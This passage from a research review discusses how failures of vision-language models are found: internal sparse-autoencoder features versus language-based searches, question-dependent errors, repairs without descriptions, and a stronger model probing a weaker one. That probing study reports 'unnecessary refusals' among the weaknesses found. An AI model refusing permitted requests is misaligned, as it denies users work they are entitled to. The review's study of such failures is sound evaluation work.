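*ConceptScope* and *FailSAE* show that internal features can capture information that captions omit, but they don't show that these features reveal failures a good language-based search would miss. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) doesn't show this either. It recovers known anatomical structures from images of animals and plants without part labels, but leaves the search for new ones to future work.

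### Failures that depend on the form of the question

A search can use the right pictures and still miss a failure if its questions test the wrong thing. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM that said the moth in a photograph was native to the East Coast of North America, when the species is native to Europe and Asia. The VLM correctly said yes when asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, so a test of recognition alone would have missed the mistake.

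Vo and colleagues tested four open VLMs on questions about famous people, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the VLM recognised the subject, then repeated the question with the subject's name in it. On 13.0% to 21.3% of all questions, depending on the VLM and dataset, the VLM recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. A pipeline that always names the subject in its questions would miss these failures.

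The recognition check was fairly easy because a VLM could pass with only a rough idea of the species. It had to say yes to the right name and no to three random alternatives of the same general type, such as other mammals. The researchers had also removed every question that any of the VLMs could answer without the picture, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary questions. Still, the result is a good reason to ask about the same picture in several ways, which a language model can do easily.

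### Can developers act on a failure without a description?

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) concludes that error groups are hard to act on without useful descriptions. If developers can't act on failures that nobody can describe, missing those failures might not matter much. The conclusion is convincing for decisions that people make, such as which photographs to collect.

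However, some repairs don't need a description of the failure. Yu and colleagues point out that developers can give the images in a weak group more weight in training. Stojnić and colleagues greatly reduced a model's sensitivity to camera and processing traces by randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale during training. This doesn't require knowing which trace causes which error.

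Better language models should also widen the range of failures that a search can describe. Zhang and colleagues found that sentences already express relations between objects that separate tags can't. In *LADDER*, a language model that read only captions found that a classifier relied on a yellow box being to the left of a red one. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, a stronger VLM tested a smaller one over several rounds and revised its list of the smaller model's weaknesses. The stronger model replaced all the starting hypotheses and found kinds of failure that none of them covered, including unnecessary refusals and nonsensical arithmetic.

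These results suggest that language-based searches can go well beyond their starting ideas. But a better language model can't identify a compression setting that no caption mentions, and a stronger VLM may miss the same unnamed shapes as the model it tests.

The share of failures that language-based searches miss is still unknown. A direct test would be to plant equally severe failures, some in properties that are easy to describe and some in properties that are hard to describe, and count how many each kind of search finds. None of these studies did this, but Stojnić and colleagues' models, which link classes to JPEG settings, could supply some of the hard cases.
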